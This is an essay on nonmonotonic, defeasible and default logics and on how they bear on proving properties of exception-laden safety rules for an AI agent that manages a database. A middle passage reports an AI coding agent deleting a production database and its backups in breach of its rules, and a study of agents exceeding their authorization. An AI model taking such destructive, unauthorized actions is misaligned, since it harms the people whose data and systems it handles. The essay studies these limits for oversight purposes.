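# Defeasible and Nonmonotonic Logics for Safety Rules with Exceptions

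## Safety rules with exceptions and what it means to check them by machine

Nonmonotonic logics are formal systems for drawing conclusions that later information can overturn. Defeasible logics are nonmonotonic logics that use explicit rules and priorities among them. Philosophers and computer scientists developed these logics because classical logic, the logic of mathematical proof, has no natural way to express a rule that holds "unless something comes up". Statutes contain many such rules, as do the instructions that companies now give to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks.

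A rule of this sort is a *defeasible rule*, meaning its conclusion is withdrawn when a conflicting rule or an exception applies. The conclusion of a *strict rule* always follows when the rule's conditions hold. An *exception* is a condition under which a rule that would otherwise apply does not.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent maintain its customer database and gives it three rules:

- **r1**: The agent must not delete customer records.
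- **r2**: The agent may delete customer records if the owner approves. This rule beats r1.
- **r3**: The agent must not delete records under a legal hold, an instruction to preserve material that a lawsuit may need. This rule beats r2.

A statement such as "r2 beats r1" is a *priority*, and the rules and priorities in force at a given time make up the *rule set*. Some months after the agent goes to work, a court orders the company to erase one customer's data, and the order brings a new rule:

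- **r4**: The agent must delete records that a court has ordered the company to erase.

The same records happen to be under a legal hold. Nobody has said whether r4 beats r3.

Dutch traffic law has the same structure. The Traffic Rules and Signs Regulations of 1990 require drivers to keep right as much as possible (Article 3). Article 13 lifts that duty in motorway traffic jams, Article 82 requires road users to follow the directions of police officers and other authorised officials, and Article 84 gives those directions priority over both signs and rules. Several articles only set priorities. Traffic signs override traffic rules, temporary signs override permanent ones, and where two speed limits apply, the lower one holds. Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act forbids anyone to endanger or obstruct traffic. Because the Act outranks the Regulations, Article 5 works as an exception to every rule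 in them, although the rules do not mention it.

Even so, the drafters left conflicts unresolved. Article 54 requires drivers who are reversing, turning or pulling out to give way to all other traffic, which can conflict with the ordinary rules on who goes first. No statutory principle settled which rule prevailed, and in 2002 the Dutch Supreme Court decided in favour of Article 54. Before that ruling, the two provisions had the same relationship as r3 and r4 in the example.

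### Why "if, then" serves badly

In classical logic, an "if, then" statement holds without exception. Rule r1 becomes "if x is a customer record, deleting x is forbidden", and r2 becomes "if x is a customer record and the owner approves, deleting x is not forbidden". For any customer record whose owner approves, both conditions hold, so the two formulas contradict each other.

The contradiction affects more than that record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) notes that in classical logic any conclusion follows from inconsistent premises. For example, "deleting x is forbidden" entails "deleting x is forbidden or the agent may publish the customer list", because an "or" sentence is true whenever one half is. The second formula rules out the first half, so it follows that the agent may publish the customer list.

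The obvious repair is to write the exceptions into the rules:

- If x is a customer record and the owner has not approved, deleting x is forbidden.
- If x is a customer record, the owner has approved and there is no legal hold, deleting x is not forbidden.
- If x is a customer record under a legal hold, deleting x is forbidden.

These formulas are consistent, and together they settle every case. But a reasoner must now prove that every exception is absent before it can conclude that the ban applies, so each further exception adds to what it must prove. Given only that x is a customer record, classical logic no longer yields the ban, because no premise states that the owner has not approved. The company wrote r1 to secure that conclusion, and now it can't draw it until somebody supplies the missing fact.

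Adding r4, the court-order rule, unchanged brings back the contradiction for any record under both an order and a hold. To avoid this, someone has to either add "and no court has ordered its erasure" to the third formula or restrict r4 to records without a hold. That person has to decide between r3 and r4, whether or not they have the authority to do so. The first formula also needs an edit if the order is to work without the owner's approval.

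The missing property is elaboration tolerance. *Elaboration Tolerance* (McCarthy, 2003) calls a formalism "elaboration tolerant" to the extent that it is convenient to modify a set of facts to take account of new circumstances. Its test case is the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. One formula in McCarthy's encoding limits a crossing party to fewer than three people. If one of the missionaries is Jesus, who can walk on water, changing the formula to leave him out of the head count gives the right answer. An English speaker could just add a sentence about Jesus, but only someone who knows the formula's exact form can change it. McCarthy called this kind of change "education by brain surgery".

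McCarthy argued that reasoning has to be nonmonotonic for additions to work that way. Readers of the puzzle assume that the boat needs nothing else to cross, and drop the assumption if they later read that rowing takes oars. McCarthy did not claim to have a formalism that handled this as well as English does.

### Conclusions that new information removes

A logic is *monotonic* if adding premises never removes a conclusion. Let Σ stand for a set of premises, Σ′ for any further premises, φ for a conclusion and ⊢ for "yields". Then the property is:

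if Σ ⊢ φ, then Σ ∪ Σ′ ⊢ φ.

Classical logic has it, which is why a theorem stays proved whatever axioms anyone adds later. A logic is *nonmonotonic* if adding premises can remove a conclusion. The field's stock illustration is Tweety: told that Tweety is a bird, one infers that Tweety flies, and on learning that Tweety is a penguin one takes it back. With Σ as the rule set r1 to r3, including its priorities, the deletion example gives:

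1. Σ, x is a customer record ⊢ deleting x is forbidden (r1).
2. Σ, x is a customer record, the owner approves ⊢ deleting x is permitted (r2 beats r1).
3. Σ, x is a customer record, the owner approves, x is under a legal hold ⊢ deleting x is forbidden (r3 beats r2).

Each line adds one premise to those in the line before it. In a monotonic logic, if the ban follows in line 1, it still follows in line 2, alongside the permission.

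Line 1 also follows without any premise about the owner. This is cautious, because the ban applies even when that information is missing. Line 2 is riskier because it permits deletion when no premise mentions a legal hold. If a hold exists but the agent learns of it an hour late, the logic will correctly withdraw the permission, but only after the records have been deleted.

Introducing the court adds a new rule as well as a new fact, and the new rule has no priority over r3. Nonmonotonic logics differ in how they handle the resulting conflict. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, when nothing resolves a conflict between two conclusions, a "skeptical" reasoner draws neither, while a "credulous" reasoner counts each as acceptable. Default logic, one of the best known of these systems, supports both approaches by allowing several rival sets of conclusions. Neither approach determines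 what the agent should do with the records.

### Obligation, prohibition and permission

The rules in the example concern what the agent must, must not and may do. *Deontic* logic studies these notions. It usually takes obligation as basic and defines prohibition and permission in terms of it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out. If O*p* means "it is obligatory that *p*", then *p* is prohibited when O¬*p* holds (it is obligatory that not *p*) and permitted when O¬*p* does not hold.

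Let *p* be "the agent deletes x". When r1 or r3 prevails, O¬*p* holds, and when r2 prevails, it does not. The fourth rule yields O*p*, so for a record under both a hold and an erasure order, the company has two opposite duties, and whatever the agent does will breach one of them. Standard deontic logic, the most studied system, has an axiom that if *p* is obligatory, then not-*p* is not, so the two duties produce a contradiction, with the consequences described above. A logic for real rule sets has to allow such conflicts and still give sensible answers about everything else.

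Defining permission as the absence of a prohibition also blurs a distinction that drafters care about. If the company had no rule about deletion, deletion would be permitted only because nothing prohibited it, which is called *weak permission*. Rule r2 grants a *strong permission*, which is stated by a rule and can override a ban.

Logicians have long compared obligation with necessity, but the two differ in a way that matters for safety. Whatever is necessarily true is true, but what is obligatory may not happen, because people and programs violate obligations. Even a rigorous proof of what an agent ought to do therefore doesn't show what it does.

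### What a certificate establishes

A *certificate* is a machine-checkable proof that a rule set has a given property. For example, the property "deletion is never permitted under a legal hold" means that, for every combination of facts in which x is under a legal hold, the rule set does not yield a permission to delete x. With r1 to r3, only two facts about a customer record affect the result, so the cases fit in a small table.

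| Owner approves | Legal hold | Deleting the record is | Because |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | forbidden | r1 applies alone |
| yes | no | permitted | r2 beats r1 |
| no | yes | forbidden | r1 and r3 agree |
| yes | yes | forbidden | r3 beats r2 |

Both rows with a hold end in a prohibition, so the property holds. The table could serve as the certificate here, but each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number of rows, and thirty facts make more than a billion. Proof tools therefore reason about the rules in general instead of listing cases. They record their steps so that a much smaller program, the proof checker, can check them one at a time. A user who trusts the checker does not have to trust the person or program that found the proof.

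Adding r4 introduces a third fact, the court order, so the table now has eight rows. Two of them combine an order with a hold. If r4 has priority over r3, the rules require deletion in both of those rows, and the property fails. If r3 has priority over r4, the property is still true. If neither has priority, the result depends on how the chosen logic treats unresolved conflicts. The old certificate is still a correct proof about r1 to r3, but the rule set now also includes r4.

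### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The certificate "deletion is never permitted under a legal hold" establishes only that the rules never permit such a deletion. It does not establish that the rules express what their authors meant or that the agent obeys them, though a reader might take it to mean either.

In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe the limits of formal proof for software in general. A formal proof shows that a program meets its stated requirements in every situation that a model of its environment allows, provided that the proof system is sound and the checker works correctly. The proof does not cover the gap between the stated requirements and what people want, or the gap between the model and the world. The paper argues that, in an open and changing setting, nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed.

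Choosing the formal definitions, proving something from them, and judging whether they capture the intended property are three separate tasks. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) calls the third task validation. It also warns that a proof can succeed because somebody restricted the inputs to an easy case. In the deletion example, a programmer might define "under a legal hold" as "has the hold flag set in the database". If the legal department sometimes announces holds only by email, the certificate is still valid, but it gives no assurance about records whose holds were never entered in the database.

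Ordinary language makes this harder. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the distance between informal requirements and precise program behaviour the intent gap, and argues that AI-generated code widens it to an unprecedented scale. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that translations of natural language into formal rules are mostly well formed but often wrong in meaning, so a proof built on them can give false assurance. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a good translation must agree with its source on every authorization decision in every state the system can reach, but existing systems typically leave the translation to a language model whose output nobody validates.

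Nobody has yet decided whether r3 or r4 should take precedence, so even a careful translation into a formula has no intention to match. Krentsel and colleagues give a similar case in which a strict limit on response time conflicts with a requirement to encrypt every request, and the specification ranks neither above the other. People also find out what they want by watching a system work. A shop owner, for example, may see the need for human approval only after an agent has paid out its first four-figure refund.

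**Does the agent obey the rules?** In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that supplies software to car rental firms. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and had misinterpreted a routine task, and the outage lasted 30 hours. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that the agent, when asked afterwards, admitted ignoring its rules, though a model's account of its own conduct is weak evidence of why it acted. The rule quoted in that article's subheading bans destructive commands to *git*, a version-control program, but the agent deleted a storage volume at a hosting provider. A literal encoding of the rule would not have covered the deletion, so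 the rule's wording may have been at fault as well as the agent's disobedience.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents exceed their authorization in controlled tests, using 286 tasks developed from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. The tasks ran in a sandbox that left the unauthorized action possible, because being able to delete a file is not permission to delete it. Agents went beyond their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across 24 combinations of model, agent software and reasoning effort. More reasoning effort barely changed the overall rate. These rates do not transfer directly to a written ban like r1, because the limit in a task can be implicit in the request. In the paper's opening example, a user asks for suggestions about which emails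 to delete, and the agent deletes some. Some of the failures may be misreadings of scope, but the results still show that a limit is a weak guarantee when nothing enforces it.

The company can enforce the rule set with a small program that sits between the agent and the database and refuses any deletion the rules forbid. It then matters much less whether the agent follows the rules itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that the guarantee in such systems depends on the correctness of the policy supplied. Engineers can also prove that the program's code implements the rule set, but this closes only one of the four gaps between intention and live operation listed in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026). For example, if a legal hold is sent by email and never reaches the program, even a verified program will allow the deletion.

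## Exceptions that can be listed and exceptions that cannot

Even if the company repaired its data so that every approval, legal hold and court order reached the program immediately, the program could still apply only the exceptions that somebody has written into the rules. These are called *listed exceptions*. The owner's approval is a listed exception to r1, and a legal hold is a listed exception to r2.

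Drafters can list an exception in several ways. Giovanni Sartor, a legal theorist, gives three wordings of one liability rule in a draft book on defeasible reasoning in law. Legislators can write that people who voluntarily cause damage are liable unless they acted in self-defence. They can put the liability in one sentence and the exception in another. Or they can make the absence of self-defence a condition of liability and tell courts to presume that this condition is met. Under all three, a claimant normally needs to show only that the other person voluntarily caused the damage, but the claim fails if it emerges that the person acted in self-defence.

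Suppose an intruder is copying the customer database one record at a time. The next records contain the addresses of people hiding from violent partners, and the agent can keep the intruder from getting those records only by deleting them. The owner is asleep, and r1 forbids the deletion. Many people would want an exception here. The company could add one the next morning, but only because someone has now thought of the case. *Open-ended exceptions* are those that people understand a rule to allow although nobody has written them down or can list them all in advance.

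### Hart's "unless"

H. L. A. Hart, the English legal philosopher, brought the word "defeasible" into legal theory in *The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights* (1949). He borrowed it from property law, where a defeasible interest ends if certain things happen and otherwise stays intact. In a passage that Sartor quotes, Hart describes a student who has learned the positive conditions for a valid contract but still has to learn what can defeat the claim that a contract exists, such as fraud or duress. These are the conditions that can follow the word "unless". Hart later disavowed the paper, but Loui reports in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism* (1995) that readers uniformly regarded its account of defeasibility as the most agreeable part.

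A student can learn a list of defences, so the contract example is compatible with a complete list. Hart went further in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, he replied partly to sceptics who held that law consists only of what courts decide and of predictions about it. They argued this partly on the ground that nobody can specify all the exceptions to a legal rule in advance. Hart agreed that nobody can, but he rejected the sceptics' conclusion, writing that "a rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." His example is someone who promises to visit a friend and finds, when the day comes, that going would mean neglecting a person who is dangerously ill. People accept this as a good reason to break the promise, but they don't conclude that there was never a rule about keeping promises.

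Hart traced the difficulty to two handicaps. Rule-makers can't know every combination of facts that will arise, and as a result their aims are partly indeterminate. People who ban vehicles from a park have chosen quiet over cars and buses, but they haven't weighed quiet against a child's electric toy car because they haven't thought of it. Likewise, the company that wrote r1 had never compared the value of its records with the safety of people in hiding, so there may be no answer to what it intended for the night of the intrusion.

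Hart thought that exceptions are easier to list for some rules than for others. Few things outweigh the importance of not killing, so a rule against killing needs only a few exceptions, such as self-defence, which drafters can state fairly simply. Where cases vary too much, legislators can set a loose standard such as "a safe system of work" and have an administrative body fill in the details, or they can require reasonable care and let courts decide afterwards what that meant. Rule r2 similarly lets the owner decide whether there is a good reason to delete a record, instead of listing the good reasons in advance, but this works only when the owner is available to answer.

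### Ross's duties and McCarthy's car

The moral philosopher W. D. Ross explained exceptions by appeal to other duties. He called a consideration a *prima facie* duty if it counts towards an act being obligatory but other considerations can outweigh it. In a 1939 passage that Sartor quotes, Ross denied that anyone can deduce what to do in particular circumstances by applying moral principles directly. On his view, a person is obliged to do the act that comes out best once the prima facie duties for and against it have been weighed. The promise to the friend still counts, but the sick person's need outweighs it. This account doesn't require anyone to list exceptions, but it gives little help to a program that has to decide about a deletion, because the weights depend on the case.

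A reason can fail without being outweighed. In the symposium *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton, 2002), Garrett Cullity argues that a promise or a pleasure normally counts in favour of an act but can stop counting altogether, for example when the promise was to do something bad. He calls such a reason "undermined". If an intruder forces the owner to approve a deletion, the approval counts for nothing. If the owner approves freely but the record is under a legal hold, the approval still counts, but r3 beats it.

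John McCarthy found the same difficulty in reasoning about ordinary actions and called it the *qualification problem*. Turning the key starts a car if the battery is charged, the tank has fuel, nobody has pushed a potato into the exhaust pipe, and so on. Anyone can add another condition, however long the list is. Drivers turn the key without checking most of these conditions.

The qualification problem contains two difficulties. A reasoner can't check every condition before acting, and nobody can write all the conditions down. McCarthy's own logic, *circumscription*, deals with the first by assuming that as few things as possible are abnormal. The rule becomes "turning the key starts the car unless something is abnormal", and the reasoner takes everything to be normal until its information implies otherwise. If it learns that there is a potato in the exhaust pipe, it will withdraw its conclusion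 only if someone has written a rule that counts a potato there as abnormal. Nonmonotonic logics in general have this limit. With them, a reasoner doesn't have to prove that the listed exceptions are absent, but people still have to list the exceptions.

### Vagueness, conflict and violation

Three other problems can look like open-ended exceptions, and each needs a different remedy.

**Vagueness** concerns the words of the rule. For example, it may be unclear whether "customer record" covers a backup copy, or a line in an error log that happens to contain a customer's name. The company can settle such doubts by defining "record" more precisely, but no definition would help with the intruder, since the entries at risk are customer records on any reading. Holton (2010), in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, makes the same point about Hart's example, where something can unquestionably be a promise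 and still not bind in the circumstances. Hart discussed the two problems close together, which makes them easy to confuse. Brian Bix separates them in an essay summarised by Ferrer Beltrán and Ratti in *Legal Defeasibility* (2012), though he adds that both leave judges with the same sort of choice.

Conflict arises between rules already in the rule set, such as r3 and r4, when only a priority between them is missing. A program can detect this before any court order arrives by looking for rules with opposite conclusions whose conditions can hold together. The same search of r1 to r4 cannot find the case of the intruder, because no rule mentions one.

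A **violation** does not change the rule. If the agent misreads a task and deletes a record without approval, r1 applied and the agent broke it. If an exception covered the deletion, the agent did not violate r1. The database log may look identical in both cases. An engineer who updated the rules to match the agent's actions would therefore permit its mistakes.

Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz (2024), in *Know your exceptions*, draw a related distinction between three kinds of case that do not fit a factual generalisation. With a counter-example, the generalisation is false; with an error, the case is faulty; and with an exception, both are correct. If two students have the same card number that should be unique, somebody made an error in registration, and the generalisation stands. Eve, a doctoral student with a bursary, is an exception to the generalisation that students have no salary. A violation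 is like an error, except that the fault is in what somebody did rather than in the data.

Sacco and colleagues also note that people sometimes leave out exceptions they know about because a simpler statement is more useful. A company lawyer might be able to name twenty grounds for deletion but write down only two. The other eighteen are missing from the rule set, but they can be listed, and the lawyer could add them in an afternoon.

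### The argument that every rule set is wrong somewhere

Hart's claim that nobody can list all the exceptions seems to threaten any attempt to prove things about safety rules. Let "the right rule" be the one that would give the correct answer about deletion in every possible case. The argument then runs:

1. The right rule has exceptions that nobody can list.
2. Every rule set is finite.
3. So every rule set gives the wrong answer in some case.
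4. So a theorem about a rule set is not a theorem about the right rule.

The argument would apply even to a company that never changed its rules, unlike the worry that a certificate lapses when somebody adds a rule.

Moral philosophy supports the first premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) defines generalists as those who think that principles are the best way to understand morality, and *particularists* as those who deny it. The particularists' main argument is that any rule has an exception, and that adding the exception to the rule produces a new rule that also has one. Suppose the company permits deletion to keep addresses from an intruder. The intruder may turn out to be a security tester whom the company hired. If the company excludes testers, one of them may be using the contract as cover for a theft. Thomas Aquinas noticed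 this pattern in the thirteenth century. In a passage Sartor quotes, he wrote that people should return goods they hold in trust, but not if the owner wants them in order to fight against the holder's country, and that each condition added to the rule creates more ways for it to fail.

This evidence is inductive. Holton notes that the failure of every rule proposed so far gives us reason to doubt that exceptionless moral rules exist, but doesn't prove that they don't. Hart's remark about killing suggests that the premise matters little for some rules and a lot for others.

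The second premise is true by definition, but line 3 does not follow from the two premises, because a finite rule can cover infinitely many cases, as "every even number" does. Holton's example in the 2002 symposium is a worm compost heap. Whether it is good to add a material depends on its acidity, its quantity and the state of the heap, so the same material can help one day and kill the worms the next. A gardener can still write a finite set of principles for the heap. The argument therefore needs the stronger first premise that no finite description picks out all the exceptions. Even this premise is false if the description can be as loose as "unless deletion would be justified", so Holton states particularism as a claim about actions described in non-moral terms. A program needs a similar restriction to conditions that it can check.

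The exceptions also don't have to be infinite in number. A database has finitely many possible states, so in principle a complete table of correct answers exists. Holton observes that the particularist's worry remains if there are merely too many cases to survey. Line 3 should then say that every rule set people could actually write is likely to give a wrong answer somewhere.

Line 4 also claims too much. For example, if the right rule permits deletion in the intruder case only when there is no legal hold, then the certified property "deletion is never permitted under a legal hold" is true of the right rule too, even though r1 to r3 get the intruder case wrong. A proof about the rule set fails to carry over to the right rule only when a missing exception affects the property proved. But ruling that out would require checking the missing exceptions, and nobody has a list of them.

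### Schauer: who may add exceptions

In *On the Open Texture of Law* (Schauer, 2011), the American legal theorist Frederick Schauer argues that Hart and his followers were mistaken to think that legal rules are necessarily defeasible, with open-ended exceptions by nature. In a later essay, summarised by Ferrer Beltrán and Ratti, he defines defeasibility as the power of whoever applies a rule to adapt it on the spot to avoid an unacceptable result. Legal systems differ in whether they grant this power, so on this view defeasibility is "a characteristic of how some decision-making system will choose to treat its rules".

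The House of Lords, then England's highest court, made such a choice. In 1898 it ruled that its own earlier decisions bound it, but in 1966 it announced that it would depart from them when it was right to do so. The wording of those decisions did not change, but lawyers could now ask the court to abandon them. In Ferrer Beltrán and Ratti's collection, Richard Tur finds that common-law courts pervasively treat norms as defeasible, while Jonathan Nash finds that courts in the United States mostly treat them as indefeasible. If both are right about the courts they describe, their findings support Schauer's view that defeasibility depends on how courts treat norms.

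Some lawyers have treated a list of exceptions as evidence that there are no others. Holton traces the maxim "the exception proves the rule" to Cicero's defence of Balbus, whose Roman citizenship had been challenged. Rome's treaties with certain peoples barred those peoples from citizenship. The treaty with Balbus's home city, Gades, had no such clause, and Cicero successfully argued that citizenship was allowed where no exception had been made. The inference is not always safe. The English judge Lord Kenyon warned in 1792 that legislators may add an exception only out of anxiety, for a case that the rule would never have covered.

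In the database example, Schauer's view allows the company to forbid anyone to add exceptions while the agent is working. The rule in force is then exactly r1 to r3 with their priorities, so a certificate about the rule set is also a certificate about that rule. All of the rule's exceptions are listed, and premise 1 is false for it.

Sartor objects that this confuses a rule's logical form with the question of who has authority over it. He counts a rule as defeasible if an exception can take effect without changing the rule itself, whoever has the power to introduce the exception. Rule r1 meets this test, since r2 makes an exception to it without changing its wording. The two views are partly compatible, because r1's form allows exceptions and the company decides who may add them.

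Schauer's reply leaves open whether a company should close its list of exceptions. With a closed list, the intruder gets the addresses. Hart had warned that rigid rules settle questions in advance but "in the dark", before anyone knows what the cases will be like. If the company lets a night-shift manager make exceptions, Schauer's account doesn't determine which ones the manager should make.

### Holton: "That's it"

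Richard Holton tried to keep both open-ended exceptions and ordinary deductive logic. He saw a dilemma in Hart's "unless". If a full list of exceptions follows the word, the exceptions are not open-ended. If "there is reason not to" follows it, the rule is trivial. Sacco and colleagues describe the same dilemma for scientific laws that hold "other things being equal".

Holton's solution is a clause that refers to other rules without naming them. One argument *supersedes* another if its conditions include everything in the other's conditions and something more, and its verdict is incompatible with the other's. "That's it" means that no true rule, together with the actual facts, supersedes the argument in which the clause appears. The clause goes both into the rule and into a separate premise:

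1. x is a customer record.
2. For every x, if x is a customer record and that's it, deleting x is forbidden.
3. That's it.
4. So deleting x is forbidden.

This argument is valid in classical logic, which is monotonic, so no new information can make it invalid. When the owner approves the deletion, premise 3 turns out to be false, and the argument no longer establishes its conclusion. An argument of this form is good if the actual facts do not supersede it, even though different facts might.

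Holton accepts that every true verdict follows from some finite set of true principles together with the non-moral facts, but he denies that any single finite set is enough for all of them. He compares this with arithmetic, where Gödel showed that no finite set of axioms entails all and only the truths, although each truth follows from some axioms. Gödel's result means that axiom systems are incomplete but not therefore false, and Holton thinks the same of good moral principles that contain the "that's it" clause. This blocks the step to line 3 of the argument above. When the clause fails, such a rule set gives no answer instead of a wrong one.

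The "that's it" clause has content, because people often reach bad conclusions by overlooking something relevant. But the philosopher Timothy Williamson raised a subtler worry, that the clause could make absurd rules trivially true. One such rule is "if x is a customer record and that's it, deleting x is required". Adding an idle condition to the correct rule gives "if x is a customer record, grass is green and that's it, deleting x is forbidden". This padded rule is more specific and has the opposite verdict, so it supersedes the absurd rule in every case. The absurd rule's "that's it" condition is then never met, which makes the rule true by the ordinary logic of "if". Holton replied that a rule with idle conditions should not count as a moral principle, but conceded that the details of this restriction were not obvious.

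Premise 3 is the main problem for a machine. A proof checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from the three premises, but somebody has to supply the third. Holton grants that nobody can be certain of it and that his rules are not a procedure for reaching decisions. He intends them for justifying decisions, which he thinks doesn't require certainty. The philosopher John Horty objected to a similar proposal because reasoners can't verify that no unlisted exception holds, and he recommended default logic instead. A program guarding a database has to decide whether to allow the deletion before it happens, so it needs a policy for acting when premise 3 is unverified.

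Conflicts between rules are a further difficulty. Neither a legal hold nor a court order includes the other, so by Holton's definition neither r3 nor r4 supersedes the other. A true rule about records under both would supersede r3 or r4. If no such rule exists, premise 3 is true in both arguments, and deleting the record is both forbidden and required. Moral philosophers may be willing to assume that morality always contains a tie-breaking rule, but a company's rule set often lacks one.

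Holton's extension of the idea to law brings him close to Schauer. He says an observer could write out the legal rules that exist at any given moment, but nobody could list the rules that a judge might legitimately create by finding a relevant difference between a new case and the old ones. For example, employment at will let either side end a contract for any reason or none. In the *Monge* case of 1974, which Sartor describes, the judges added that an employer who dismisses someone out of malice, bad faith or retaliation breaches the contract. If judges can do this, something has to stop them from inventing an exception whenever they dislike a result. Further rules about when to make exceptions would need "that's it" clauses of their own. Holton answers that judges also have attitudes about what counts as a legitimate distinction, which constrain them independently of the rules.

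### Alchourrón: tacit assumptions

The logician Carlos Alchourrón opposed nonmonotonic logics and wanted to get the same results with classical logic. He thought interpreters should write any exception they can identify into the rule, as in the rewritten versions of r1 to r3 above. This has the drawbacks already described, and Sartor objects that the rewritten text would also no longer record why one consideration outweighed another. His example is European data protection law, which generally requires consent for processing personal data but has many exceptions, each protecting a competing interest. A flat list of conditions would omit the reasons for these exceptions, which interpreters need to decide how far each one extends.

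For exceptions that nobody has stated, Alchourrón offered a definition in *Detachment and Defeasibility in Deontic Logic* (1996). Let fA stand for A together with everything that a speaker tacitly assumes in asserting a conditional about A. The defeasible conditional A > B then means:

□(fA → B)

A > B means that, necessarily, if A and its tacit assumptions hold, B holds. This conditional is strict, but A > B is defeasible because adding a condition to A can change the assumptions. For example, "If x is a customer record, deleting it is forbidden" may assume that the owner has not approved. "If x is a customer record whose owner approves, deleting it is permitted" does not assume this, so the two statements are consistent.

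The drawback is that B no longer follows from A and A > B alone. A reasoner also needs to know that the assumptions hold, which is almost what Holton's premise 3 requires. But Holton uses the other true rules to decide whether something is an exception, whereas Alchourrón uses what the rule-maker took for granted. In one version of his view, a circumstance is an implicit exception if the rule-maker was disposed, when making the rule, to reject the rule for that circumstance. Aristotle had proposed a similar test for judges, saying that they should correct a law as the legislator would have done if present.

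Ferrer Beltrán and Ratti report that Ricardo Caracciolo rejects this dispositional account because it has radically sceptical consequences for legal interpretation. Hart's point about indeterminate aims suggests another problem. The company may have had no disposition at all about intruders and hidden addresses, in which case the definition doesn't settle whether the intrusion is an exception. In the same collection, Juliano Maranhão argues that the interpreter creates the exception and thereby turns the system of rules into a more refined one. If he is right, a company that adds an intruder exception has replaced its rule set, not just spelled out an exception already implicit in r1.

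Even when the assumptions are determinate, someone has to state them before a program can use them. Jorge Rodríguez, also in that collection, argues that if a rule's force depends on the absence of defeaters that nobody can specify, drawing any conclusion from it would require assessing every one of them, which is difficult if not impossible. Alchourrón's notation represents the whole unwritten list with the letter f, but a program needs the contents of that list to decide whether fA holds.

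## Default logic

Default logic lets a reasoner apply a rule without a premise stating that no exception holds, as long as nothing the reasoner accepts implies that the rule fails in the case at hand. Raymond Reiter presented the system in a technical report, *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (Reiter, 1979), and in a journal article of the same name a year later.

### Defaults and extensions

A *default* has three parts, written A : B / C. The reasoner must already have derived A, the *prerequisite*. B, the *justification*, must be consistent with what the reasoner accepts, so ¬B must not follow from what it accepts. If both conditions hold, the reasoner adds C, the *conclusion*. A default can have several justifications, and each must be consistent in this way. A *default theory* is a pair (D, W), where D is a set of defaults and W is a set of classical formulas that the reasoner treats as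 certain.

For a single customer record, let *forbidden* mean that deleting it is forbidden and ¬*forbidden* that deleting it is permitted. The first three rules of the deletion example become:

- **r1**: record : forbidden / forbidden
- **r2**: record ∧ approved : ¬forbidden / ¬forbidden
- **r3**: record ∧ hold : forbidden / forbidden

All three defaults are *normal*, meaning that each one's justification is the same as its conclusion. Under r1, the reasoner concludes that deleting a customer record is forbidden if that is consistent with everything else it accepts.

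"Everything else it accepts" includes the conclusions of other defaults, which depend on consistency in the same way. Reiter dealt with this circularity by guessing the whole set of conclusions first and checking it afterwards. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, set out the check for a guess E as follows:

1. Start with E₀ = W.
2. To get Eᵢ₊₁, take all the classical consequences of Eᵢ. Then add the conclusion of every default whose prerequisite follows from Eᵢ and whose justifications are each consistent with E.
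3. Repeat step 2 without end and pool the results. Call the pool Γ(E).

The guess E is an *extension* if it is a fixed point of Γ, meaning that Γ(E) = E. Step 2 tests consistency against the whole guess, not just what the reasoner has derived so far, so the procedure can check a guess but can't produce one.

Every extension consists of the classical consequences of W together with the conclusions of some of the defaults, so a finite set of defaults leaves finitely many guesses to check. If W contains only *record*, there are four:

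| Guess: consequences of W and | Defaults that apply | Γ(E) adds to W | Extension? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | r1 | forbidden | no |
| forbidden | r1 | forbidden | yes |
| ¬forbidden | none | nothing | no |
| forbidden and ¬forbidden | none | nothing | no |

The first guess fails because it leaves out a conclusion that the defaults support, and the last two fail because they contain conclusions that nothing supports.

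If the owner approves, W also contains *approved*. The second guess still passes, because *forbidden* contradicts the justification of r2 and blocks it. But the third guess now passes too, because r2 supports ¬*forbidden*, which contradicts the justification of r1. The theory therefore has two extensions, one that forbids the deletion and one that permits it. Adding a legal hold still leaves two extensions. The hold lets r3 also support the ban, but r2 can still apply first and block both r1 and r3.

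Some default theories have no extension. The smallest example has the single default ⊤ : ¬a / a, where ⊤ is a formula that is always true. If a candidate extension leaves out *a*, the default applies and adds it. If the candidate includes *a*, the default cannot apply and nothing supports *a*. Thomas and Vollmer (2010) note in *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* that a theory with n defaults can have any number of extensions from 0 to 2ⁿ.

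### In some extensions or in all

Extensions make the credulous and sceptical approaches precise. A credulous reasoner accepts whatever belongs to at least one extension, so for the approved record it accepts both the ban and the permission. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what belongs to all extensions, so it accepts neither.

The safety of sceptical acceptance depends on how the company programs the guard on its database. If the guard blocks a deletion only when every extension contains the ban, the approved deletion goes ahead, even under a legal hold. If the guard allows a deletion only when every extension contains the permission, it blocks the approved deletion. The second guard is safer, but with these three defaults the owner's approval would never have any effect.

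The second guard would allow any deletion when a theory has no extensions, because every formula then trivially belongs to all of them. A certificate about what all extensions contain therefore needs to include a proof that at least one extension exists.

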